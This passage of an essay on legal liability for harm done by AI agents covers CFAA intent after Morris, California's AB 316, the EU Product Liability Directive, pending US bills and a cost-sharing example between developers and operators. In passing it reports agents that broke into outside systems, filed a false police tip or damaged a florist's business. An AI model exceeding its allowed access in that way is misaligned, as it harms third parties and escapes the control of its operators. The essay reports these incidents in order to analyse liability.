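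American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. The florist has a stronger claim because the agent damaged something physical instead of only cancelling orders. Agents mostly act on data, so the limit on financial losses could defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

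### The Morris worm and the problem of intent

Breaking into a computer can also be a crime. The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its best-known early case concerned a program that did more than its author intended.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes how he tried to keep it inconspicuous. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how many times each computer would be checked. Computers across the country slowed down or crashed, and when Morris and a friend sent out instructions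 for stopping the worm, the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

At the time, the law punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. It ruled that intending the access was enough, even though he had not meant to disable the computers.

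Congress has since rewritten this part of the law. The current text, published by GovInfo, separates three offences:

- knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss

The last offence is closest to the one Morris committed, because it requires no particular state of mind about the damage.

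Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but it did so more often than he planned and caused damage he didn't intend. Anthropic's staff wanted their models to attack only simulated targets, so nobody at the company intended even the access. The Morris decision therefore doesn't help to establish intentional unauthorised access, the element that is hardest to prove against a developer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

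Some lawyers see recklessness as a way around this. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be liable if it turned off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it connected to outside networks. They cite Morris and a 2021 case against Porsche, in which a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had unintentionally damaged a car's system.

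This argument mixes up two elements of the offence. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and, separately, that the defendant recklessly impaired data or a system. Turning off safeguards may be reckless with respect to damage, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. In the Porsche case, by contrast, the company presumably meant to send the update. Civil claims under the CFAA face the same difficulty because only people harmed by a violation of the Act can bring them.

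The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that after several such incidents, companies can no longer say they didn't know what their models could do. That is true, but such knowledge is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. A driver can know that speeding can kill without intending to kill anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look at a CFAA charge for these incidents under current law.

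Prosecutors seem to agree so far. ABC News reported in September that the FBI had announced no investigations, and that its director, Kash Patel, wanted to concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. None of the laboratory incidents fits that description. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that nobody had filed criminal charges against OpenAI by 13 October.

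### Laws and rulings in force by December 2026

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on this area of law, the statute covers individuals as well as businesses, so in California it would apply to both the café and the developer.

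AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that they could not have foreseen the harm, that they took ordinary care or that the victim was partly at fault. A company can therefore revive part of the forbidden defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument will become less convincing as reports of similar incidents accumulate.

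The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for the damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. The victim still has to prove the defect, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to win compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

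Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data used purely for business. The florist's flowers would not qualify, nor would the bookings that PocketOS lost. A lost place in a gym class is not a listed kind of damage. The directive would better fit a case in which an agent destroyed someone's family photographs, unless the agent ran on free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which is exempt. The directive puts liability on manufacturers, so each country's ordinary law still governs an operator who grants careless permissions.

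Courts have said more about what AI systems tell their own users than about how agents affect other people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found it liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

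The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead because the chatbot app could be a product and the claim concerned defects in its design. The court also refused to let the companies appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The court ruled before trial, at a stage when it assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

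*Garcia* would help the florist by making it harder for a developer to argue that software is a service rather than a product. But the florist's claim differs because the harm came from an operator's permissions as well as from the product. As of August 2026, Cohen and colleagues knew of no court that had decided how to assess intent under the CFAA when an AI system rather than a person carried out an intrusion.

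### The American dispute over new laws

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that making AI's creators liable for their products was the surest way to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). He also opposed exempting AI laboratories from liability. At a White House meeting on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

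The administration has also threatened to enforce existing law. An executive order in June directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against people who use AI for illegal access. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed its false police tip, a new White House task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

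Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if victims can win them. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is too broad for civil cases, because a careless developer or operator can still be liable for negligence, but it is much stronger for criminal cases and for harms that happen despite reasonable care.

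Two proposals from October 2026 address these gaps. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the CFAA. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the bill's main provisions. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

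This would remove the problem of intent for developers. A company that tests how well its models can hack knows they might be able to, so a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal law rarely punishes ordinary carelessness. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison, but compensation and fines seem more proportionate for a mistake such as a misunderstanding about an internet connection.

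The bill also covers only hacking. The café's agent used a working login the café had given it, so the bill would probably not help the florist.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The florist could then recover the $40,000 from the developer without finding out how it had trained the model. The café, whose login made the accident possible, would be less likely to have to pay, unless the developer could recover part of the money from it.

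Neither proposal had become law when news outlets described them in October. Hawley's office announced the Senate bill on 1 October, and Graham (2026) reported the same day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it. Trahan's text was a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee that held a 30 September hearing stressed competition with China instead.

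Earlier proposals divide liability in other ways. Under the AI LEAD Act, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable in the developer's place only in limited cases, such as when they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Giving an agent too broad a login fits neither example well. By contrast, the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would regulate conduct rather than liability by requiring companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

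Without waiting for Congress, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. Attorneys general make such requests to protect evidence that a later investigation might demand, without accusing anyone. Mills reports that California's attorney general has also opened an inquiry. The states may have an easier task than federal prosecutors because consumer-protection law generally doesn't require proof that a company meant to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could be used in a similar way.

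### Who should have to pay

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle today's agents if courts adjust it. On this view, developers should usually bear the cost of harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the expense through their prices. Economists call such a party the least-cost avoider. Herbosch would hold users responsible for risks they understood, as when a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. The main adjustment Herbosch proposes is to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would be a large change because much of an agent's behaviour comes from training.

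The RISE Act, another Senate bill, takes the point about informed users much further. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when "learned professionals" use AI to serve clients. This is reasonable if the professional can check the AI's answer, but much less so if an agent has already acted by the time anyone checks.

Others want developers to be strictly liable. Ohm recommended this to the Senate, and The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would move risk from society to companies that expect vast revenues. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Under its model bill, a victim could collect the full amount from any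 developer in the chain, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. A developer could not argue in its defence that its model "acted on its own". The florist's loss was not catastrophic, so the florist would have to rely on other law.

There is also a case for making operators strictly liable. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI systems, reasoning that operators control how a system is used and benefit from it. The EU never adopted the proposal. The argument fits the café well, because only the café knew what the agent was for and which login it had. It fits less well when a small business can barely configure the agent it buys and cannot inspect its training.

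Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability against all these stricter rules. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so if they had to pay for every harm, they might hold back models that do more good than damage. But under negligence, a person harmed by a careful company gets no compensation, which is hard to justify to a florist who gained nothing from the agent.

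To help victims with proof, Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model acts much as a criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Anat Lior, another law professor, similarly told Axios that a court need not examine a self-driving car's software to infer fault when the car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan's proposal seems a good compromise for agents that break into strangers' systems. It would help less with ambiguous cases, such as when an agent deletes a file that reasonably appeared to be rubbish.

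### A hundred operators and one developer

The economic arguments are about which rule leads people to take worthwhile precautions. An invented example shows why making one party pay can fail even if that party is better placed to prevent harm.

Suppose 100 operators use agents built on the same developer's model. Without precautions, each operator's agent causes an expected $1 million of harm to third parties every year. Limiting an agent's permissions costs its operator $50,000 a year and prevents 90% of the harm. The developer can also spend $3 million a year improving the model, which prevents 80% of whatever harm remains.

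| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Developer's fix only | $3 million | $20 million | $23 million |
| Limited permissions only | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Both | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |

Limited permissions do most of the work, but the fix is still worth buying afterwards, because it saves another $8 million for $3 million.

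If only operators have to pay for harm, each limits its agent's permissions, because spending $50,000 avoids an expected $900,000 in claims. The developer has no legal reason to buy the fix, so the total stays at $15 million. If only the developer has to pay, it buys the fix, but the operators have no reason to limit permissions, and the total is $23 million.

The parties could sometimes correct this by contract. If operators bear the cost of harm, the fix would save each of them $80,000 a year, and an equal share of its price is only $30,000, so the developer could make the fix and charge more. If the developer is liable instead, it could require its customers to limit their agents' permissions. But 100 operators may struggle to organise a joint payment, especially if each hopes the others will pay for a fix that benefits everyone, and the developer may be unable to check how its customers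 set up their agents.

Another solution is to split the cost of harm between the developer and the operators in fixed percentages. The developer's fix costs $3 million and saves $8 million, so the developer will buy it if it bears more than 37.5% of the harm. Once the fix is in place, limiting permissions costs each operator $50,000 and saves another $180,000, so operators must bear at least about 28% for this to be worthwhile. Both will therefore act if the developer's share is between 37.5% and about 72%. An even split falls within that range and doesn't require anyone to calculate who was more to blame.

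A negligence rule could also lead both parties to take precautions. If courts knew these figures, they would find either party careless if it left out its own precaution, so both would act to avoid paying. The victims would then bear the remaining $2 million. If operators instead had to pay every victim but could recover money from a developer that carelessly omitted the fix, both would still have reason to act, and the victims would be compensated.

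The example assumes a great deal:

- Everyone knows what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents.
- The fix works equally well whether or not operators limit permissions.
- Limited permissions do not make the agents less useful.
- The owners of affected systems can do nothing cheaper themselves.
- Everyone who owes money can pay it.
- Every victim notices the harm, traces it and claims the full amount.

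The last assumption is particularly unrealistic, since neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-ins. Suppose only one victim in ten claims. A liable operator would still limit its agent's permissions, because this would cost $50,000 and save $90,000 in claims. But if the developer had to pay for the harm left after operators took care, the fix would save it only $800,000 in claims and would no longer be worth the $3 million cost. Courts could raise the damages to make up for the missing claims, or governments could require companies to tell victims. At the Senate hearing, according to 葉, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that the industry had no mandatory reporting of rogue models.

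### When it pays not to look

The example also assumes that the developer already knows about the fix. In practice, the developer has to look for dangerous behaviour first, and its findings can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This would be especially harmful because society depends heavily on developers to discover them.

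Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records. A company that cared only about its legal costs might never have started such a search. Strict liability would stop a developer from using ignorance as a defence, but a victim who never learns what happened cannot sue under any rule.

Cohen and colleagues advise their clients to document each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks considered and who approved it, because companies can also use these records to defend themselves against a charge of recklessness. This gives companies a reason to assess known risks before a test, but less reason to search old transcripts for unreported harm or to record warnings they chose to ignore.

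One response is to reward openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that offers companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. Full immunity would leave victims to bear their own losses, which is a lot to ask of them in exchange for information about how they were harmed. A narrower bargain could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report problems they find and still let victims claim compensation.

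Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks. Before there was a victim to bring a lawsuit, such an inspector could have asked Anthropic and Irregular to test whether their exercises were really closed to the internet.
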